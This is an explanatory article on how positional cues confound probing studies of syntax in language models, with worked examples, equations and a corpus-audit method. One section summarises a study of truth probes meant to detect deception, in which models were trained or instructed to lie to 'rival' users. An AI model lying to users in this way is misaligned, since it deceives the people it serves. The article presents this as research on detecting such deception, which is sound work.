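# Positional confounds when probing language models with rule-generated sentences

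## Probes, generated sentences and the problem of position

Probing is a method for finding out what a language model's internal states encode. A researcher runs sentences through a trained model, records the vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentences from those vectors. If the probe can identify which noun is the subject in sentences it wasn't trained on, researchers usually infer that the vectors carry information about subjects.

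That inference depends heavily on the sentences. Many experiments on syntax use sentences that a program assembles from rules, because the rules also supply exact labels. But sentences made this way are regular, so the answer tends to appear in a predictable position, and a probe can score well by using a word's position in the string. In a positional confound like this, some fact about position predicts the label throughout the corpus, so a high score may reflect position, structure or both. In *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, a study of Dutch, Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022) warned that a probe trained on sentences from their grammars could use relative position to bypass the actual problem.

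### From a sentence to a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors around it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation. At layer 0, before the vectors have been combined, the representation holds only the word and its position in the sentence. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) therefore uses layer-0 vectors as a baseline that cannot contain syntax. When a word spans several tokens, researchers often average the token vectors to get one per word, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

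An experiment by Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, shows the whole procedure. The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the task was to find the main auxiliary, the helping verb that belongs to the main clause. In "the cat will sleep" that is "will". The smaller of their two BERT versions has 12 layers and gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. They froze BERT's weights, so that nothing in the model could adapt to the task, and passed the vectors to the probe one at a time. For the vector $e_i$ of token $i$ the probe computes

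$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma(w \cdot e_i + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The targets for "the cat will sleep" are 0, 0, 1, 0. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i) \,\right],$$

which is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. At test time the token with the highest output counts as the probe's guess for the sentence, and accuracy is the share of sentences with a correct guess. Lin and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer on 40,000 sentences. On 10,000 further sentences of the same kind the probes were nearly perfect at every layer.

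The probe is deliberately weak. It has access to one vector at a time and cannot compare words, so any information it uses must already be in that vector. This is a good argument that the information comes from BERT, but the information could be the word's position in the sentence, since the vector can encode that too.

Other probes predict relations between words. The best known is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It uses a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance $\lVert B(h_u - h_v)\rVert^2$ between the representations $h_u$ and $h_v$ of two words approximates the number of steps between those words in the tree. Linking the closest pairs gives a predicted tree, and one possible score is the share of true links that appear in it.

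In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a probe $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$, the representation of input $x$ at layer $l$ of a model $f$, to a property $z$. The probe's score depends on the probe itself, the model, and the data used to train the model and to train and test the probe. Researchers have read a high score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of how readable or extractable the property is, often without defining these terms. Belinkov also notes that finding a property in a representation does not show that the model uses it.

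Much of what is known about syntax in language models rests on scores of this type. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review with a cut-off of July 2025, found 337 articles on the syntactic knowledge of transformers, the family that includes BERT and nearly all later language models. Of these, 147 used probing, and 85% of those reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may account for part of that figure. They also found that the success rate of probes hardly varies from one syntactic phenomenon to another, although models' outputs show that some phenomena are clearly harder for them than others. Probing needs some scrutiny because it nearly always gives a positive result.

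The evidence is also old for the field. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique appeared in print. Researchers have nevertheless extended the method to larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) applied structural probes to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, each about twenty times the size of BERT-large.

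### Why researchers generate their sentences

According to the same review, probing studies use natural text more often than controlled sentences. Most natural text is easy, which is a serious drawback for questions about structure.

The standard illustration is subject-verb agreement in English. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Attractors are rare. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have none and only 0.25% have three or more.

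A system can do very well on natural text while using little grammar. Linzen and colleagues trained one small network on full sentence openings from Wikipedia and another on only the common nouns from those openings, in order. Both had to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural. The noun-only network was wrong 4.2% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to 46.4%, against about 6% for the network trained on all the words. This difference barely shows in an average over ordinary sentences.

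Generating sentences avoids two problems with searching a corpus for the hard cases. Linzen explains that hand-parsed corpora are too small to contain many such cases, and that automatic parsers make most of their mistakes on the complex sentences the researcher wants to find.

The simplest generator is a template, a fixed sequence of word slots. "The [noun] [verb] the [noun]" produces sentences such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the bird followed the bear". With 20 nouns and 10 verbs, and no noun used twice in a sentence, this template gives 20 × 19 × 10 = 3,800 sentences. The first noun is always the subject, so every label is known in advance.

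A context-free grammar is more flexible. It consists of symbols and of rules for replacing each symbol with other symbols or with words. Here is a cut-down version of a grammar from the appendix to *Open Sesame*, where a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
S    → NP VP
NP   → Det N | Det N RC
VP   → Aux VI | Aux VT NP
RC   → Rel Aux VI
Det  → the | my | your
N    → cat | bird | bear
Aux  → can | will
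VI   → sleep | swim
VT   → comfort | love
Rel  → that
```

Generation starts from S, the sentence, and applies rules until only words remain. S becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Expanding the noun phrase to "Det N" and the verb phrase to "Aux VI" can produce "the cat will sleep". Expanding the noun phrase to "Det N RC" instead adds a relative clause (RC) and can produce "the cat that can swim will sleep". In both sentences, the main auxiliary is the word in the Aux slot that the verb phrase rule introduced, so the program can label it without parsing. The derivation tree records which rules were applied, but not which words were chosen. A template is in effect a single derivation tree with its word slots left open.

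A probabilistic grammar adds a probability to each alternative, which controls how often each construction appears. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) defines such a grammar by five components: the symbols that rules can expand, the words, the rules, the start symbol and the probabilities. If some rule can reintroduce the symbol it expands, as when a noun becomes an adjective plus another noun, sentences have no maximum length, so the grammar can generate an unlimited number of them.

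Generating sentences by rule gives researchers more data and more control over sentence structure. The English Web Treebank, a standard hand-annotated corpus, contains 16,622 sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 for their tests, split equally among one, two and three levels of nesting, although sentences with three levels hardly occur in ordinary writing. They could also use adverbs to lengthen the gap between subject and verb without adding a competing noun ("the mouse quickly and silently moves"), whereas longer gaps and competing nouns usually occur together in natural text.

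Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, argue that templates remove the natural diversity of sentence types and leave "unintended regularity for models to latch onto". They largely reproduced a published positive result about syntax with a model that tracks only sequences of up to four words and cannot represent sentence structure. They tested the behaviour of language models and trained no probes, but a probe trained on template sentences is exposed to the same regularity.

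### One template

A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents grammatical subjects might train a probe on sentences generated from the same template as "the dog chased the cat".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Is it the subject? | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Is it word 2? | no | yes | no | no | no |

The last two rows are identical for every sentence that the template can produce, so a probe's accuracy at finding the subject always equals its accuracy at finding word 2. A score of 100% is therefore consistent with a model that represents subjects or one that represents only word order. Adding more sentences from this template does not help, and neither does testing on new nouns and verbs, because the probe can still pick out word 2 when the words were not in its training data.

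The only way to tell whether a probe responds to the intended property or to position is to include sentences in which position doesn't predict that property. The same applies to other cues. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether probes for grammaticality respond to how probable a sentence is, since models on average give grammatical sentences higher probability. In one condition, it therefore fits the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that depended on probability alone should then fail on new sentences.

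Position is hard to separate from the property being probed because it can predict a label in several ways. Each rule below finds the subject in "the dog chased the cat".

| Positional cue | Rule | A sentence that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Pick word 2 | yesterday the dog chased the cat |
| Distance to the verb | Pick the noun one word before the verb | the dog near the trees chased the cat |
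| Order among nouns | Pick the first noun | near the trees the dog chased the cat |
| Position combined with length | Pick word 2 of five, or word 3 of six | the dog chased the big cat |

Adding sentences that begin with "yesterday" removes the "word 2" cue but leaves the "first noun" cue intact. The cue in the last row, position combined with sentence length, is easy to miss. If a corpus mixes "the dog chased the cat" with "yesterday the dog chased the cat", no single position is always right, but the length of the sentence determines which position to pick. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used this combination for one of their baselines, which are classifiers with no access to the model's representations.

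### Linear and structural rules

All four rules in the table are linear rules, which depend only on the order of words in the string. A structural rule depends on how the sentence is built, for example "pick the subject of the main clause". The distinction comes from an old debate about how children learn to form questions. A learner could turn "the zebra does chuckle" into "does the zebra chuckle?" by moving either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?".

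McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, turned this into an experiment with a context-free grammar and a vocabulary of 75 words. They trained networks from scratch to produce the questions rather than probing existing ones, but their design shows how a corpus can control for one positional cue and leave another in place. The main auxiliary falls at different places in different sentences, so a fixed word number can't identify it, but in every training question it is the first auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues did this deliberately, to find out which rule a network would learn when the data fit both. Lin and colleagues borrowed the design for probes, so the near-perfect scores reported above could have come from the rule "pick the first auxiliary", which was correct in all of those sentences. A researcher who builds such a corpus by accident gets the same scores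 and has no reason to suspect them.

An attractor is a word that a linear rule would wrongly pick. In "near the trees the dog chased the cat", "trees" is an attractor for the rule "pick the first noun". This definition is broader than the one used in work on agreement, where an attractor must come between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) uses the same two conditions but allows parts of speech other than nouns. The condition on number makes sense when the task is to choose between "is" and "are", because a noun with the same number as the subject leads to the right verb form anyway. When the task is to find the subject, picking that noun is just as wrong as picking one that differs in number.

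Diego-Simón and colleagues tested a variant of the structural probe on sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", where the attractor, "cat", stands right next to the verb. The probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. It made more errors when the two nouns agreed in number. The probe had been trained on natural web text, in which most linked words are neighbours, so a probe can learn a positional cue even without template-generated training sentences. The probes in the study still recovered syntactic links far more accurately than a baseline built on linear distance, so distance explains some of what they had learned but far from all of it.

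## How position reaches a probe and why the probe uses it

A language model has to encode word order because English relies largely on it to show which noun is the subject. The model therefore needs the same positional information that can mislead a researcher. Models get this information in different ways, and how they get it affects the layers at which a probe can find it.

### How order enters a representation

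BERT and nearly all later language models combine the vectors of a text through an operation called attention. For each token $i$, a layer multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors of length $d$. It then computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens and adds up the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

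The output $o_i$ is a weighted average, and rearranging the other tokens does not change it. As *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains, a model with only this operation cannot account for the positions of its input tokens. "Dog" would get the same vector in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", and no probe could use that vector to determine whether the dog was the subject.

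BERT supplies the missing information at the input. According to the paper that introduced the model, *BERT* (2018), the input vector of a token is a sum of three learned vectors: $t_i$ for the token itself, $s_i$ for the segment it belongs to (BERT can take two sentences at once) and $p_i$ for its position. A linear probe at layer 0 therefore computes

$$w \cdot x_i = w \cdot t_i + w \cdot s_i + w \cdot p_i.$$

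The last term depends only on position, so training may produce weights $w$ that pick out the third token whatever the word is. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the position vector can reach the higher layers.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) compared RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with a version trained without these position vectors. They fitted linear probes to the final layer of each model. One probe, trained on 2,000 examples, used the vectors of two words from a sentence to predict which word came first. Its accuracy was 81.5% for the ordinary model and 50.4%, about chance, for the other. A second probe predicted a word's position from its vector alone, and explained 68% of the variance for the ordinary model and 3% for the other. They tested this second probe only on words that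 were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised which of them tend to come early.

Many current models add no position vector at all. They use rotary encoding, which works inside attention. In the simplest case, with queries and keys of two numbers each, the layer rotates the query of token $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and the key of token $n$ by $n\theta$. If the angle between the two was $\varphi$ before the rotation, their dot product becomes

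$$\lVert q_m \rVert \, \lVert k_n \rVert \cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\theta\big).$$

The same procedure rotates longer vectors one pair of numbers at a time. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that position enters the attention weights only through the offset $m-n$. The equations in *Translution* (2025) show that the layer leaves the values unrotated, so position changes how much each token contributes to the average but not the value it contributes.

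This difference affects the layer-0 baseline. BERT's layer-0 vectors include position, whereas a rotary model's encode only the word. If a probe on a rotary model scores much higher at layer 10 than at layer 0, the gain could come from positional information that the layers in between added.

### The causal mask

Most large language models are trained to predict the next token, so the prediction at each position must not use later tokens. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weights on those tokens to zero. BERT has no such mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides.

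The causal mask alone gives a model information about position, because the first token can draw only on itself while the tenth can draw on ten tokens. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a causal mask and no position encoding. The largest reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned position vectors. They then trained a probe, a small network, on each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers the representations carried clear positional information, and by the middle of the network the probe was about as accurate as on the model with position vectors. Positional information declined again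 in the final layers of every model they tested.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the model in effect counts the tokens before each position. Their comparison with BERT-style training, which uses no causal mask, supports the idea that the mask makes this possible. With BERT-style training, perplexity was 147.18 without position encodings and 4.06 with learned position vectors.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that the information is there before any training. They fed random vectors into a causal model with random, frozen weights, and a probe could still estimate each token's position. The reason is statistical. In an untrained model the attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at position $m$ is roughly the average of $m$ independent random vectors, and averaging more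 vectors gives a smaller spread. If the weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, each component of the output has variance

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m},$$

where $d$ is now the width of the whole model. In BERT every position averages over all $L$ tokens, so the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ everywhere and gives nothing away. After training on real text, the lowest layer of a causal model still followed the predicted pattern closely, while higher layers departed from it.

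The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only about 1% between positions 100 and 101. This fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe became less accurate later in the text. It is a problem for generated sentences of five to ten words, because their words are all at early positions, where the signal is clearest.

Researchers still dispute how much the mask contributes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained small models on data in which the useful information was concentrated at particular positions. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models could learn a bias towards the beginning of the sequence but not towards the end. The paper concludes that the mask favours early positions but does not amount to a full position encoding. Even so, a probe on short sentences would have some positional information to use. *Why Are Positional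 Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) limits the claim about the mask to models with several layers, and adds that practitioners knew of the effect before large language models.

### What a single vector gives away

Lin and colleagues directly measured how well a probe could recover position from the smaller of their two BERT models. The probe had the same form as their probe for the main auxiliary, and it had to find the $n$th token of a sentence, for $n$ from 2 to 9. They left out $n = 1$ because every BERT input begins with the same special marker. They used natural sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, 10 to 30 tokens long, with 21,142 for training. The input vectors with and without the position component served as reference points.

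At layers 1 to 3, the probes were nearly perfect for every $n$. From layer 4 onward, accuracy fell sharply as $n$ increased, although every layer stayed between the two reference points. Lin and colleagues infer that BERT discards much of its positional information between layers 3 and 4, possibly to make room for hierarchical information.

That inference is less reassuring for anyone who probes the middle layers than it seems. The experiment measures how well a linear probe can single out one exact position. Approximate position may survive, as Abdou and colleagues found in RoBERTa's final layer. The losses were also smallest for small $n$, and template sentences are short. Lin and colleagues suspect that part of the pattern comes from natural language, since few parts of speech can begin a sentence and so the word itself helps a probe identify early positions. In a template corpus, the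 word helps at every position. "The dog chased the cat" has nouns only at words 2 and 5, so a probe that can detect nouns has just two positions to distinguish when it finds one.

A token's vector also contains information about its neighbours. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a small network to predict, from one word's BERT vector, the word a fixed number of places to its left or right. The network had an output vocabulary of 8,282 words and 43,124 training examples.

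| Word to identify | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| The previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| A word two places away | 24.2% | 6 |
| A word three places away | 14.7% | 5 |

At layer 0, where the vector does not yet include any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%. Kunz and Kuhlmann call their figures conservative, since a probe that misses the exact word may still recover a similar one. On a rule-generated corpus, the probe would need even less information. To apply the rule "pick the noun one word before the verb", it needs to know only that the next word is a verb.

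Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a probe reading a single vector can still use information about several words, because attention has already combined it by the time the probe receives its input. In "the dog chased the cat", for example, the vector for "dog" can encode "noun" and "followed by a verb" separately. A linear probe can add these up and find the subject, even though nothing in the vector represents "subject". This undermines Lin and colleagues' defence of their one-vector probe, which was that it cannot compare words.

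From this they form the context-only hypothesis, which says that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words for its task. In their view, a study that claims to find linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and none of the baselines or restrictions on probes that they reviewed could do so, including the popular control tasks with random labels. They also suggest that BERT may beat ELMo, an older model, on syntactic probes because its vectors record the immediate neighbours more exactly. The best accuracy for identifying the next word from ELMo's vectors was 43.7%.

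Neighbouring words could more plausibly explain why a probe links a verb to the noun beside it than why it links a verb to a subject ten words back, because accuracy falls quickly with distance. Almost all the links in single-template corpora are between nearby words. This explanation also overlaps with the positional one, because when every sentence has the same shape, a word's position and the kind of neighbours it has can be inferred from each other.

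### Position in current architectures

Kunz and Kuhlmann worked with models from 2018. Newer designs encode position differently, and some give their layers less positional information. In a hybrid such as Command R7B, most layers use rotary encoding but attend only to a window of nearby tokens, while the remaining layers attend to the whole text without position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured how this affects the positional information a probe can recover.

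Each of their prompts lists 20 objects and their boxes in the form "the hat is in Box A". A linear probe used the vector of the box letter to predict the object's place in the list, from 1 to 20. They trained it on 1,000 prompts and tested it on another 1,000. The three models each had 665 million parameters and the same training settings, and differed only in how they handled attention and position. The researchers probed layer 15 of 30, the last one before the models retrieve an answer.

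As a control, a second probe predicted the object in the box from the same vectors. The researchers had shuffled the objects in the list between prompts, so an item's position did not predict its object.

| Model | Place in the list | Object in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Rotary encoding in every layer, half the layers windowed | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Rotary encoding in windowed layers only | 82.7% | 99.4% |
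| Chance | 5% | about 1.2% |

The control helps explain the drop in the middle column. If the third model had been worse overall, or its vectors harder for a linear probe to use, accuracy on the objects should have fallen too, but only position became harder to recover. The object label is independent of position, so the 99% accuracy on it cannot come from position. With a single-template corpus, we could not rule out position in this way for the label "subject".

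Even the lowest figure, 82.7%, is more than sixteen times chance, so moving to a newer architecture doesn't remove the problem. It may not even reduce it for single sentences. Enouen and Galhotra expect the loss of positional information to shrink as the window approaches the length of the text, though they have not tested this. The windows in these models span 128 tokens, which is much longer than a generated sentence of ten words.

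Models also rely on this positional information. Enouen and Galhotra tested 22 publicly available models by copying internal vectors from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that each answer would show how the model had looked it up. Qwen2.5 72B, which has rotary encoding in every layer, retrieved items by their place in the list in 65% of the cases that fitted one of three known mechanisms. For Gemma-4 2B, a hybrid, the figure was 22%. Because these models use position, it is unlikely to disappear from their representations as they improve.

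### Why training does not favour structure

Whether a probe uses the positional information available to it depends on its training, and training on a single template does not favor structure over position.

The probe's loss depends only on its outputs and the labels. If every sentence comes from a single template that puts the subject at word 2, "is the subject" and "is word 2" have identical labels. Training a subject probe and a second-word probe from the same starting point is therefore the same calculation and gives the same probe, whichever property the researcher meant to detect.

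The form of the representation then decides the outcome. Suppose a vector contains two features: one of size $a$ that gives the label according to position, and one of size $c$ that gives the label according to structure. Write $z_p$ and $z_s$ for the two labels, each $+1$ or $-1$, so that the vector is $(a z_p,\, c z_s)$. In the training data $z_p = z_s$, and every vector is a multiple of $(a, c)$. If a linear probe starts from zero and adjusts its weights by ordinary gradient descent, each step moves the weights along $(a, c)$, so they end up as $k(a, c)$ for some positive number $k$. On a new sentence the output is

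$$k\,(a^2 z_p + c^2 z_s).$$

If the positional feature is twice as large as the structural one, it contributes four times as much to the probe's output, so the probe follows position when the two disagree. A penalty on large weights, which many probes include, leads to the same proportions. Real representations spread features over hundreds of dimensions, but the example shows how a probe can favor one rule when both fit the data perfectly.

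Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied this choice experimentally in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They distinguish a target feature, which always determines the label, from a spurious feature, which often occurs with it. Two quantities should predict which feature a model uses. Evidence is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target, so that relying on the spurious feature gives the wrong answer. Extractability is how easily a classifier learns to detect a feature, and they measure it in bits. A classifier trained on a first portion of the data predicts the labels of the next portion, its errors add bits to a total, and the procedure repeats with ever larger portions. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low total.

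The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small network trained from scratch. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, which takes about 400 bits.

| Target feature | Cost in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 |
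| The first number equals the last | 397.64 |

The network learned to detect whether the number 1 occurs without making errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples contradicted the spurious feature. When it had to detect whether the first number equals the last, it kept relying on the number 2 even when a large part of the training data contradicted it.

Lovering and colleagues then used English sentences generated from grammars. BERT, T5 and other pre-trained models had to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 datasets, each with its own target feature and spurious feature. Some of the spurious features were positional cues that a carelessly written grammar can produce. In one case the verb of each grammatical sentence agreed with the noun directly before it as well as with its subject, and in another the grammatical sentences were longer. The models did better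 across all types of test sentence when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for BERT and 0.57 for T5. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model could learn each feature separately with at least 90% accuracy, so an inability to learn the target feature cannot explain the failures.

Probes therefore don't always rely on position. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models used it even if the training data contained no evidence against the spurious one. This also helps explain the main-auxiliary experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which probes on BERT's middle layers mostly followed the structural rule although a positional rule fitted the training data equally well. The outcome can differ by layer because layers differ in which features are easy to extract.

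A single-template corpus is the extreme case because it contains no evidence against position. Extractability alone then determines which feature the probe uses, and researchers usually don't know in advance how extractable each feature is. Lovering and colleagues' findings may not carry over to probes, because they fine-tuned whole models, which can change their representations during training, whereas a probe has to use the representation as it is. They also report a correlation and haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use one feature over another.

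### Two labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) contains an unusually clean example with frozen models. It uses a game to test truth probes, which are linear probes that read from a model's internal states what is true, whatever the model says. Researchers have proposed these probes as a way to detect deception. In the game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit if the user is an ally and the opposite if the user is a rival.

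On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on ally trials may detect either one, just as a probe trained on one template may detect subjects or second words. Rival trials separate the two because the prescribed answer there is always false.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which reward training had taught to lie on every rival trial tested. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen trial with bit 1 above one with bit 0, so 0.5 is chance. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, ranking nearly every pair in reverse. As detectors of the prescribed answer, the same probes scored 0.994, since the two scores must add to one. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same internal states.

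The second result shows that the representation contained the truth. With only the first result, a researcher might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or erase it. We can't tell exactly how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probes may be detecting a stored copy of it.

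Like extractability, the outcome varied. In the models where the final-layer probe was reversed, probes trained on ally trials detected the truth perfectly at some earlier layers. In two other models, which had learned to always give rivals the same answer, the final-layer probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which had been instructed to deceive rivals but had no reward training. Both probes were trained on ally trials, the first with the standard instructions and the second with a reworded version. On new ally trials with the reworded instructions, both probes were right every time. On rival trials with the reworded instructions, the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080.

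## Measuring how much position gives away in a corpus

A researcher can measure how well position predicts the labels in a corpus before running a language model. This audit needs only the sentences and their labels. The researcher lists the positional cues, trains a classifier on each cue alone, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. These classifiers are position-only baselines, since they use none of the language model's representations.

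This method adapts the partial-input baseline, which researchers use to audit other language datasets. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher reduces every training and test example to one chosen part of the input, then trains a new model from scratch and tests it on the reduced data. The paper's example is SNLI, a dataset in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, which means a model can solve much of the dataset without doing the task. A positional audit keeps only a word's place in the string.

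### Choosing the cues and the candidate words

The cues to test include absolute position, order among nouns, distance to the verb, sentence length, and combinations of these. They also include neighbouring words, because Kunz and Kuhlmann showed that a single word's vector contains a good deal of information about the words around it.

When a cue has only a few possible values, a lookup table can store the label that most often goes with each value in the training data. No other classifier that uses only this cue is more accurate on that data.

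The choice of which words the probe classifies also changes what counts as a good score. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) trained classifiers to recognise a verb's subject. In one of its corpora, five of the six words tested in each sentence were not the subject, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time.

### Four templates

Suppose a probe has to decide for each noun whether it is the main subject, and the corpus comes from these templates:

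| Template | Length | Subject | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the dog chased the cat | 5 | word 2 | word 5 |
| 2. the dog near the house chased the cat | 8 | word 2 | words 5 and 8 |
| 3. yesterday the dog chased the cat | 6 | word 3 | word 6 |
| 4. near the house the dog chased the cat | 8 | word 5 | words 3 and 8 |

In a corpus built from templates 1 to 3, position alone predicts whether a noun is the subject with 100% accuracy, because a noun at word 2 or 3 is always the subject and a noun at word 5, 6 or 8 never is. This is true even though the subject appears in two different places and template 2 puts another noun between the subject and the verb.

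Template 4 breaks this pattern, with "house" at word 3 and "dog" at word 5. If all four templates are equally common, we can count one sentence from each, which gives ten nouns. Six of them are not the subject, so the majority class gives 60%. The lookup table for position does better:

| Position | Subjects | Other nouns | Correct with the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
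| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 4 | 6 | 8 of 10 |

Predicting from position alone therefore reaches 80% accuracy. Adding sentence length raises this to 90%, because word 3 is always the subject in six-word sentences and never in eight-word ones. The only remaining conflict is at word 5 of the eight-word sentences, which is "house" in template 2 and "dog" in template 4.

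### Mutual information

Accuracy registers only whether the best guess is right. Mutual information also registers how certain the guess is. It is the amount by which knowing the position reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(\text{label};\text{position}) = H(\text{label}) - H(\text{label} \mid \text{position}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is certain has an entropy of 0. Four of the ten nouns are subjects, so

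$$H(\text{label}) = -0.4\log_2 0.4 - 0.6\log_2 0.6 = 0.971.$$

After we learn the position, uncertainty remains only at words 3 and 5. Word 3 accounts for two of the ten nouns and is evenly split, which leaves 1 bit. Word 5 accounts for three nouns, of which one is a subject, and leaves 0.918 bits. The average over all ten nouns is

$$H(\text{label} \mid \text{position}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.918 = 0.475.$$

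Position supplies the difference, 0.495 bits before rounding, or about half of what there is to know about the label. The same calculation works for the other cues:

| Cue | Accuracy | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority class) | 60% | 0 |
| Sentence length | 60% | 0.020 |
| Order among nouns | 80% | 0.322 |
| Position | 80% | 0.495 |
| Distance to the verb, before or after | 90% | 0.646 |
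| Position with sentence length | 90% | 0.771 |
| Part of speech two words to the left | 100% | 0.971 |

Order among nouns and absolute position predict the label equally accurately, but position gives more information because it fully determines the label for five of the ten nouns. Order does so for only two, the third nouns in templates 2 and 4. Sentence length gives almost no information alone but adds 0.276 bits when combined with position, which testing each cue separately would not have shown.

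The last row shows why checking position alone is not enough. In all four templates, a noun is not the subject if the word two places to its left is a verb or a preposition, as in "chased the cat" and "near the house". If that word is a noun or an adverb, or if there is no such word, the noun is the subject. This rule reflects English grammar, which marks objects by placing them after verbs and prepositions, so one could argue that it isn't really a shortcut. But the rule needs no representation of the sentence as a whole, and a probe that follows it would fail to match each verb to its noun in "the dog near the house that burned chased the cat".

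### Scoring the baseline like the probe

A baseline gives a fair comparison only if it is tested on the same task as the probe. Suppose the audit counted all 27 words in the four sentences, not just the nouns. Always answering "no" would be right for 23 of them, or 85%. A lookup table for position would also get 23 right, so position would seem to provide no information. But a probe can usually detect nouns, and among the nouns, using position raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. The baseline should therefore include information about which words are nouns.

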